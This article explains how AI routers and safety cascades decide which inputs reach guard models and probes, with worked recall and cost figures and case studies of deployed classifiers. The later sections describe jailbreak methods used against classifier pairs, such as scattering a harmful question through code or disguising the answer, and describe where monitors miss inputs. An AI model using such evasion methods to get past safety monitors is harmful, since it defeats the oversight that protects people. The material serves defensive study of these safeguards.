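# How AI routers decide which safety checks an input receives

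## What is a dispatcher, and where does it sit in an AI system?

A dispatcher is a component of an AI system whose output determines which model, safety check or person handles an input next. It is learned, meaning that engineers trained it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A chat service such as ChatGPT may contain several large language models of different size and price, plus other models that only detect dangerous requests and answers. Running all of them on every message is slow and expensive, so operators often put a small, fast dispatcher in front of them to choose which ones to use. Routers, screening classifiers and orchestrating agents (models that assign parts of a task to other models) can all be dispatchers. Their mistakes can cause safety failures, even where the designers only wanted to save money.

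### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chat service which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but a few may want to hurt someone, and it is hard to distinguish them by the wording of the question.

The message first reaches a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case "probably fine" and "worth a closer look". The classifier produces a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The operator has set a threshold, the score at which the system starts to treat a message differently. This message scores 0.15 and the threshold is 0.2, so it goes straight to an answering model without further checks. A route is any path an input takes after the dispatcher's decision, including this one.

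A slightly different wording might have scored 0.4. The system would then have escalated the message, or sent it to a further check or a person. The further check might be a guard model, which judges whether a prompt or response is harmful and does not answer the user. It might also be a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce its next word) instead of its text. Probes add little computation because the answering model computes those numbers anyway.

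If the guard model clears the message, the user gets an ordinary reply and never learns about the check. If it flags the message, the service can refuse, use a fallback (a different model that answers the flagged request), or queue the conversation for a human reviewer. Meanwhile, a second dispatcher may have separately decided whether the question is hard enough to need the expensive answering model.

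Some dispatchers sort whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in January 2026 the company began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day its owner is active. Accounts it classifies as belonging to minors get safeguards for teenagers. An adult misclassified as a minor can correct this by verifying their age with a selfie. Such an adult is a false positive, the general term for a harmless input that a system flags, escalates or reroutes.

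Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier scores 900 of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones above the threshold. Recall, the share of harmful inputs that a classifier catches, is therefore 90%. For a dispatcher, the relevant measure is routing recall, the share of harmful inputs that it sends to the check meant for them. The other 100 harmful messages are missed escalations, and improving the guard model won't help with them because it never receives them. The 2% of harmless messages amounts to 19,980 false positives. The guard model therefore receives 20,880 messages, an escalation rate of about 2.1%, and more than 95% of them are harmless. A lower threshold would catch some of the 100 missed messages but escalate many more harmless ones, while a higher threshold would escalate fewer harmless messages but miss more harmful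 ones.

### Five arrangements

Dispatchers appear in five main arrangements, and one service may combine several of them:

- A router picks the answering model for each request, weighing the expected difficulty against the price.
- A cascade runs a cheap model or check on everything and a costlier one only on what the first passes up.
- A router among guard models picks which of several specialised guard models should judge an input.
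- Fallback after a flag takes a suspicious request away from the usual model and has another model answer it.
- Triage for human review selects the few conversations or actions that a person will look at.

The last of these can have consequences outside the software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 May 2026 describe an optional feature that lets a user name a trusted contact. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that points to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT may notify that contact.

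The word "router" also names a part inside mixture-of-experts models that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of the model's own subnetworks. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) rightly treats this as a different thing, since it happens within a single model and is hidden from the application.

### Why operators do not run every check on every input

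A system can do without a dispatcher and run every check on every input. This design is easier to reason about because no check is skipped, so a harmful message gets through only if the checks misclassify it. Operators use dispatchers anyway because running every check costs more, adds delay and produces more false positives.

Elbakoury and colleagues calculate how much money routing saves when requests are split between a cheap and an expensive answering model. Let ρ be the price of the expensive model divided by the price of the cheap one, and let φ be the share of requests that go to the expensive model. Compared with using the expensive model for everything, routing cuts the bill by a factor of ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ). With their illustrative prices, ρ is about 25, so sending 5% of requests to the expensive model cuts the bill by a factor of about 11, and sending 2% cuts it by a factor of about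 17. The formula is slightly different for a cascade of safety checks, because the cheap check runs on every input, including those that go on to the expensive check. At the same price ratio and a 5% escalation rate, the cascade still cuts the bill by a factor of about 11.

These savings shrink quickly if the escalated inputs are long. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the 2% of requests that go to the expensive model each contain 100 times as many tokens as the others, and the saving falls from about 17-fold to 1.46-fold. A safety cascade's savings would shrink in the same way if long documents or agent transcripts were the inputs most likely to be flagged by the first screen.

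A safety check that must finish before the user sees anything adds its running time to the wait. The operator can reduce this delay by running the check alongside the answering model, but then sometimes pays for a reply that the user never sees.

Putting a classifier before the guard model can also reduce false positives. In the million-message example, if the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, running it on everything would flag 9,990 of them a day. Behind the classifier, it would receive only 19,980 harmless messages. Its error rate on these would probably be higher because they look suspicious, but even at 10% it would flag 1,998, a fifth as many. The drawback is that 100 harmful messages never reach the guard model.

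All of this assumes that the dispatcher's score distinguishes between inputs, which takes more than being right on average. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 90% of requests correctly, an expensive one that answers 99% correctly, and a router that can't tell requests apart. The router always predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model. This matches the model's actual success rate but doesn't show which requests will fail. To reach 98% correct answers overall, the operator must send about 89% of requests to the expensive model. If that model costs 25 times as much per request, routing reduces the total cost by a factor of only about 1.12 compared with using the expensive model for everything. A screening classifier with the same defect would have to escalate nearly all inputs to catch most of the harmful ones.

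### From cheap answers to the GPT-5 router

Dispatchers for language models began as a way to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) described the cascade in the form that later work adopted. The system sends a question to a cheap model, and a small scoring model rates the answer between 0 and 1. If the rating clears a threshold, the user gets that answer; otherwise the system sends the question to the next model on the list. In one test, the system used financial headlines to determine which way the price of gold was moving. It accepted answers from GPT-J, a small open model, that scored above 0.96, and answers from the mid-priced J1-L that scored above 0.37. It sent the remaining questions to GPT-4. This cost a fifth as much as using GPT-4 alone, and accuracy was 1.5% higher, partly because the cheap models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. Across the paper's datasets,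 the system matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

A cascade runs the cheaper model first, then judges its answer to decide whether to escalate to the larger model. Each escalation takes a complete run of the larger model, so the operator pays for two runs whenever the cheaper model fails. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) names this as the main limit on the savings.

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built routers that choose between a strong and a weak model before either one answers. Each router uses only the question to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. The question goes to the strong model if that probability is at or above a threshold, and to the weak model otherwise, so only one model runs. They trained the routers mainly on about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies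 from two anonymous models, and added questions with known answers and judgments from GPT-4. On public benchmarks, the routers cut costs by more than half without a substantial loss of quality. In one example, a router recovered half of the quality gap between the weak model and GPT-4 by sending about 37% of questions to GPT-4, while a random split would need to send 50%.

The same design became common. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025), a study of how attackers can mislead such systems, describes it as a lightweight classifier that scores the complexity of a query. In this design, the operator tunes a threshold on representative traffic until a chosen share of queries goes to the strong model.

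This training doesn't teach the router which requests are dangerous. The votes in Chatbot Arena record which answer people preferred, and a harmful request written in short, plain sentences may look easy to the router. A target for average quality can also hide failures on rare requests. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that answers 99% of traffic correctly but fails on every question of one kind, such as those about a particular type of drug interaction. A router that sends everything to this model meets a 99% average quality target but fails everyone who asks that kind of question. Harmful requests are a similarly rare group. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest a separate minimum quality for each segment of the traffic or, where the strong model is mandatory, a fixed rule that always sends the protected group to it. The rule would help, but a dispatcher would still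 have to recognise which requests belong to the group.

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a real-time router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from live use: when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over, whatever the conversation was about.

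None of those criteria measures harm, though the type of conversation may overlap with it. The choice of model still mattered for safety, because the two models were not equally robust. OpenAI tested both with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of its refusals. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, the reasoning model produced unsafe output 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6% of the time, so a routing decision based on speed and difficulty could also make an unsafe reply more likely.

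### Does ChatGPT still have such a router?

For most users, no. OpenAI has removed most of the routing by difficulty and kept some switching for safety.

GPT-5's router was unpopular from the start. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users resented losing control and losing older models they were attached to. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for pro users and said that it had fixed faults in the routing. It also added a manual choice between automatic, fast and thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). Researchers who spoke to Goldman still expected routing to last. Robert Nishihara of the AI company Anyscale pointed out that a company can upgrade one part of a routed system without disturbing the others. Aiden Chaoyang He of TensorOpera expected developers to alternate between routing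 specialised models together and consolidating them into one. Later events at OpenAI look more like the alternation that He predicted, and the system card had already announced a plan to merge the models.

The decision about when to think began to move into the model itself in November 2025. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before responding, while a separate Auto option continued to route between models. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, from 2026, still includes the phrase "a single auto-switching system", but the company retired automatic switching on the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026.

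Users of those plans now choose how long the model should think. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists levels from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Sol serves all of them when GPT-6 is selected. This fits the aim in OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that more effort should feel like the model taking extra time, without a change of mode. For business customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically when Instant is selected, unless the user turns the setting off. With GPT-6 selected, this changes the amount of thinking but need not change the model.

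Enterprise and education workspaces have also lost automatic switching, except where the customer has set up specialised medical routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features. OpenAI also kept the right to switch models for safety when it withdrew automatic switching from Plus and Pro. It had begun testing such safety switching in September 2025, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025).

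## How much protection is lost when the dispatcher misses?

Moving a conversation to another model for safety, as ChatGPT still does, protects only the conversations that the dispatcher picks out. The same is true of a guard model behind a screening classifier, so neither system can catch a larger share of harmful inputs than its dispatcher escalates.

### The recall ceiling

Consider a cascade that blocks an input only if a cheap screen escalates it and a guard model then flags it. By the definition of conditional probability,

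system recall = routing recall × the guard model's recall on the harmful inputs that reach it.

The equation holds whether or not the two checks make related mistakes. The last factor can't exceed 1, so system recall can't exceed routing recall.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful. The screen has 95% recall and wrongly escalates 2% of harmless inputs, and the guard model has 98% recall. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a deployed cascade. The screen escalates 95 harmful inputs and 19,998 harmless ones, 20,093 in all. If the guard model catches 98% of those 95, the system catches 93.1 harmful inputs on average, a recall of 93.1%. Of the 6.9 that get through, the screen missed 5 and the guard model missed 1.9.

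Replacing the guard model with a perfect one would raise system recall only to 95%. Improving the screen's recall from 95% to 99% without changing the guard model would raise system recall to 97%. The screen's failures are also harder to notice, and the operator has to estimate their number by auditing a sample of the traffic that the screen let through.

In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), Viola and Jones built a cascade of 38 stages that searched an image for faces. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces today's monitoring cascades back to the pair's earlier work. The detection rate of such a cascade is the product of its stages' rates, so ten stages that each detect 99% of the faces reaching them detect only about 90% overall. Viola and Jones therefore made the early stages very permissive. They describe a first stage that uses just two image features, with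 its threshold lowered until it passed every face in the validation set, along with half of everything else. A safety screen should have the same bias, since a later check can correct a false positive but not a miss.

### Do the two checks miss the same inputs?

In Viola and Jones's formula, each stage's rate applies to "the examples that get through to it", but a guard model's published recall is usually measured on a general collection of harmful inputs. The two figures can differ because the screen has already removed some harmful inputs, and it doesn't remove them at random.

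In the example, a guard model with 98% recall on all harmful inputs would miss 2 of the 100. If the screen escalates both, the cascade catches 93, a recall of 93%. If both are among the five the screen misses, the guard model catches everything that reaches it, and the cascade's recall is 95%. If the screen's misses and the guard model's misses are independent, recall is 93.1%, near the bottom of this range.

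Doctors face the same problem when they give a second test only to patients who test positive on the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) warns that a poor first test keeps patients who have the disease from getting the second, which spoils the result even if the second test is excellent. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of paratuberculosis in French sheep, calculates the combined recall of tests in series by multiplying the two recalls and adding a covariance term, which describes the overlap between the tests. In the cascade above, the covariance can lie anywhere from −0.001 to 0.019. Medical researchers often assume that it is zero. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they do this because it simplifies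 the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

It is doubtful that language models' errors are uncorrelated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap classifier-like models with more expensive language models at grading text against a rubric. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the cheap models, the more expensive models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Cascades from a cheap model to a more expensive one saved money but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

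Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Differences in ability mattered more than differences in company. The errors of two leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a leading model and a small open one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models, but a shared developer or base architecture raised it too.

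These experiments concern grading and preferences, not screens for harmful requests, and their results conflict on whether a cheap model and an expensive one fail on the same inputs. An operator would have to measure the overlap for its own pair of checks. Strong overlap would bring the cascade closer to its 95% ceiling, and the guard model could have caught fewer of the inputs that the screen missed. It could have caught 3 of the 5 with the greatest possible overlap, compared with 4.9 if the errors are independent.

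### Running both checks on everything

The operator could instead run both checks on every input and block any input that either one flags. If the checks' errors are independent, 5% × 2% = 0.1% of harmful inputs get past both, so recall is 99.9%.

Overlap between the misses now lowers recall instead of raising it. If the guard model misses only inputs that the screen also misses, recall falls to 98%. If they never miss the same input, it rises to 100%. If they missed the same input 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, a figure borrowed from Hossain and colleagues, recall would be 99.2%, compared with 93.8% for the cascade.

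The drawback of running both checks on every input is the extra compute. If the screen uses 1 unit of compute per input and the guard model uses 100, running both on everything uses 101 units per input, while the cascade uses 1 + 0.020093 × 100, or about 3. The table also shows how many harmless inputs each arrangement would block if the guard model wrongly flagged 1% of them, independently of the screen.

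| Arrangement | Recall if errors are independent | Possible range of recall | Cost per input | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, blocking only if both flag | 93.1% | 93–95% | 3 | 200 |
| Guard model alone on everything | 98% | 98% | 100 | 9,999 |
| Both on everything, blocking if either flags | 99.9% | 98–100% | 101 | 29,800 |

In the last arrangement, the operator could skip the guard model whenever the screen has already flagged an input, since the system will block it anyway. That saves only 2 units because the screen flags so few inputs. Lowering the screen's threshold is a more useful compromise. If this raised its recall to 99% and its false positives to 10%, the cascade would use about 11 units per input and catch 97% of harmful inputs.

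Blocking an input when either the screen or the guard model flags it catches 6.8 more harmful inputs than the original cascade. The guard model catches 4.9 of these in traffic that the screen had let through. The other 1.9 are inputs that the screen flagged and the guard model wrongly cleared. Catching these takes no extra computation, but it requires blocking every harmless input that the screen flags, which few services could tolerate at a rate of one in fifty.

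Once an operator limits false positives, adding a check can lower recall. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of checks on requests that pair a picture with text, with thresholds set for a target of at most 5% false positives. On one benchmark with the small model SmolVLM2, a probe alone caught 34.9% of unsafe requests, and a more compute-intensive pass with a safety prompt caught 10.1%. Blocking a request only if both flagged it reduced recall to 4.2%, though it produced no false positives in the test. Blocking if either flagged it gave 20.6%, still well below the probe alone, probably because the two checks had to share the false-positive limit and the weaker one used part of it while catching few additional unsafe requests. The 99.9% in the table assumes that both checks keep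 their original thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues also report a bookkeeping mistake in an earlier implementation. It counted detections as if the system blocked every input flagged by either check, but counted the use of the more resource-intensive check only on inputs that the probe had flagged. In the worked example, this would mean reporting 99.9% recall at 3 units per input, which no arrangement of these two checks can achieve.

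### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try again after a refusal. If each attempt independently has a chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For the cascade, q is 6.9%, so the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 66%. A perfect guard model behind the same screen would reduce this only to 54%. If both checks ran on every input and their errors were independent, the chance would be 1.5%.

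Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will block all 15 copies of a message if it blocks the first, and light rewording may not change much. If 6.9% of harmful requests always got through and the rest never did, the average chance of success would still be 6.9% after 15 attempts. More generally, when some requests are easier to get through than others, and the attempts on each one are otherwise independent, the average chance of success after repeated attempts is lower than the formula gives. The same problem arises with repeated medical tests. Fanshawe and colleagues use a repeated stool test for colorectal cancer to show why analysts must allow for dependence between results.

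Other forms of dependence between attempts help the attacker. A person can learn from each refusal, keeping the wording that got furthest and changing the rest, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. But fourteen blocked requests from one account are much stronger evidence of bad intent than one, and a service that counts them can suspend the account before the fifteenth. The 66% figure therefore describes blind, unrelated attempts, and a determined attacker may do better or worse.

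### When is a further check worth its cost?

Decision theory gives a rule for individual inputs. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, given what the dispatcher can observe. Let s be the guard model's recall on inputs of this kind, L the cost of a miss, and c the cost of running the guard model. If the dispatcher doesn't escalate, the expected loss is pL. If it does, the service pays c and still suffers the loss when the guard model fails, so the expected total is c + p(1 − s)L. Escalation is cheaper when

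p × s × L > c.

In the worked example, c is 100 units. About 0.47% of the escalated inputs are harmful, so with s at 98%, checking them is worthwhile on average if a miss does more than about 21,600 units of harm. Only 5 of the 979,907 inputs the screen lets through are harmful. Checking all of these is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 20 million units of harm, or 200,000 times c. An operator who believes that a miss is worse than this should run the guard model on every input. The answer may well differ by subject, because missing a request for help with a dangerous pathogen could do far more harm than missing an insult. The escalation threshold should then be lower for pathogen requests.

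The rule leaves out the harm the guard model does by blocking innocent users. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless inputs and each mistake does harm W, then (1 − p) × f × W should be added to c on the right-hand side. When harmful inputs are this rare, the extra term can easily exceed the cost of computation.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces the idea of declining to decide back to at least a 1957 paper by Chow on classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains the cost-based version, in which the classifier should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of abstaining. For a dispatcher about to let an input through, that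 means escalating when pL > c. This is the rule above with s = 1, so it assumes the next check never fails.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A dispatcher's score between 0 and 1 often ranks inputs well without being a probability. An operator who puts such a score into the formula as p will escalate too much or too little.

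### Learning to defer

Rejection learning does not account for who handles the rejected input. From 2018, researchers developed an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system uses examples of a particular expert's decisions to learn when to hand an input to that expert, human or machine. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add the classifier's losses on the inputs it keeps to the expert's losses on the inputs it hands over. If only wrong answers are penalized, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Chow's problem is the special case in which deferring always carries the same penalty.

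This also affects how one should train the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one and the classifier can draw only straight boundaries. A classifier trained alone to fit both groups fits neither. Training it together with the rule for deferring lets it specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. By the same logic, the best screen for a guard model is not necessarily the one that scores highest by itself.

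Many cascades nevertheless defer on confidence alone, passing an input on when the first model's highest probability for any answer falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the optimal rule is to defer when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. The first model's confidence is enough if the second model is equally reliable on every input. In the escalation rule, a single threshold on p is enough when s, L and c are constant, because only p then varies.

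Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which confidence can mislead, and tested them on image classifiers:

- The second model is a specialist. They trained one on all the dog pictures in a large image collection and only a small fraction of the others. Deferral on confidence sent it difficult pictures of other things, on which it was no help.
- Some labels are random. The first model is rightly unsure about these inputs, but the second can't do better, so the call is wasted.
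- The inputs change after training. The researchers trained both models with few examples of some classes and tested them on a balanced set. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the first model's confidence didn't reveal.

In all three, a small extra network did better. It used the first model's output probabilities to estimate how much the second model would help, without running the second model. This advantage was not guaranteed. When the specialist was trained on somewhat more non-dog pictures, its mistakes became harder to predict, and one version of the network overfitted its training data.

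The specialist case resembles a guard model trained for one kind of harm. The screen may flag a message for reasons that this guard model can't assess, and escalating it there would achieve little. Confident errors cause a different problem, because a rule that escalates only uncertain inputs will miss any harmful message that the screen confidently classifies as harmless.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors by uncertainty-based routing in a test of safety monitoring. In the first, a user asked for the best way to damage someone's car, and a probe confidently rated the conversation low-stakes. The probe's uncertainty ranked only 100th in a batch of 128, too low for escalation to a larger model that would have corrected the rating. In the second, the probe correctly rated a wrist scan report low-stakes, but the report was sent to the larger model,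 which got it wrong.

Their remedy is a separate probe that predicts how much the larger model's score would improve on the first probe's. When up to 35% of inputs could go to a strong larger model, routing by these predictions raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over routing by uncertainty. When the larger model was weaker than the first probe on average, the gain was 6.6 points, partly because the system learned to send it fewer inputs than the limit allowed. With the strong model, the predictions' rank correlation with the true benefit was only 0.33. The test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, but in the worked example only one input in 10,000 is harmful, so a dispatcher would have far fewer examples from which to learn where the guard model helps.

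## How does a cheap screen decide when the expensive check runs?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run safety cascades that send whatever the first stage flags to a guard model. This rule is simpler than training a system to predict how much the guard model would help. Google DeepMind has tested a variant that runs the guard model only when the first stage's result is uncertain. The three companies' systems differ in what the first stage takes as input, what it was trained to recognise, and whether its score still affects the decision after the guard model has run.

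### Claude Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes how a cascade stops Fable from helping with cyberattacks:

1. Fable processes the conversation and computes its activations, as it would without any safeguard.
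2. A probe reads the activations on all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity.
3. A guard model, which is a separate language model trained for this job, judges the escalated traffic.
4. The system combines the guard model's verdict with the probe's to determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model then answers as a fallback.

A request for a cake recipe should not set off the probe, so the guard model should not run. A request for help repairing a known hole in a web server will probably set off the probe because it concerns security, but the guard model should then clear it. A request for ransomware should set off both.

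Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on prohibited exchanges, on variations that mimic the jailbreaks it worries about most, and on attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible. The finished safeguard scored at or near the maximum on Anthropic's test of recall on harmful cyber requests, so the test can't measure further improvement. A cascade can't catch a harmful request that its probe doesn't escalate, so the probe must have escalated nearly all of the harmful requests in that test.

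Tests with adaptive attackers are more informative because the attacker can change a request after it is blocked. In one internal test, the attacker is a language model that gets 400 calls to the safeguarded model, learns when a call is blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5. An outside company, Gray Swan, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for two of the dual-use ones.

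This protection also blocks some legitimate security work. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives because Fable is better at hacking, so a harmful request that gets through could do more damage.

SC Media also described a two-stage safeguard in Fable 5, but its first stage looked for signs of misuse. The Fable 5.1 card refers to traffic "flagged as cyber related", a broader target that would send more innocent security work to the guard model. In November 2026 Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two forms differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

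### How a probe turns activations into a score

Anthropic modelled the cyber safeguard on its earlier defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how the probe in the latest of these works. Every layer of a language model produces its own activations for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For token t, with activations x_t, weights w and constant b, the probability of harm is

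p_t = σ(w · x_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number, called a logit, to a value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose two activations are 2 and −1, their weights are 1.5 and 1, and the constant is −1. The logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) − 1 = 1, and the probability is about 0.73. A real probe does the same with many thousands of activations, and training adjusts the weights until the scores fit labelled examples.

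Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as the reply appears, so that the system can stop a harmful reply before it is finished. If two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

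Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. They also gave each position in the text a different weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If m_t is the averaged logit at token t, the weight is

e^(m_t/τ) divided by the sum of e^(m_s/τ) over all tokens s.

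The parameter τ, which controls how sharply the weights differ, is set to 1, so a position with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with −2. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it flags the exchange later. In a harmless exchange, any confident flag is penalized heavily. This matches how the system works in use, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

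Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by people paid to attack Anthropic's models. None of these people's exchanges were used in training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, and so did probes trained without the averaging or the weighting. The full probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

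The probe added almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only someone with access to the main model's activations can use a probe, and each new model needs a new one because a probe's weights fit only the model it was trained on.

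### Constitutional Classifiers++

The probe was the last of several changes to Anthropic's weapons safeguard. The original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Attackers found two ways around the pair. Some scattered fragments of a harmful question through harmless-looking text, such as software code, and told the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so that the output looked harmless without the input. These tricks also make the model worse at its task. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two lower scores made them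 worry that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

They first replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute than the pair. Next they built a cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. They set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks, and the second's so that it flagged no more than 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

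In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the small first classifier. The table shows how each version performed with paid attackers and real users. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
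|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from the cascade. Moving from one classifier to two cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and a more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of 3 of that. The first-stage classifier was small, but it ran on every exchange and so made up 77% of the remaining compute. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange it checks, the two-classifier cascade averages about 0.43 units per exchange, with 1/3 from the first stage and 0.1 from the second. The final system replaces the first classifier with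 a probe that uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so it averages about 0.055 units, an eighth as much.

In a trial on a month of real conversations starting on 1 December 2025, the probe would have escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the system would have refused about 500. The system would therefore have allowed more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. At this threshold, the probe would be unusable if it blocked everything it flagged.

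The reduction in refusals is smaller than it first appears because the 0.38% comes from the original system. The version of the pair that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison refused 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the two versions just before it.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, because it rests on a single successful attack. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the final system were only as robust as the two-classifier cascade, and successes came independently, attackers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. The systems are also hard to compare because they guarded different Claude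 models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions during testing. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why the probe keeps a vote

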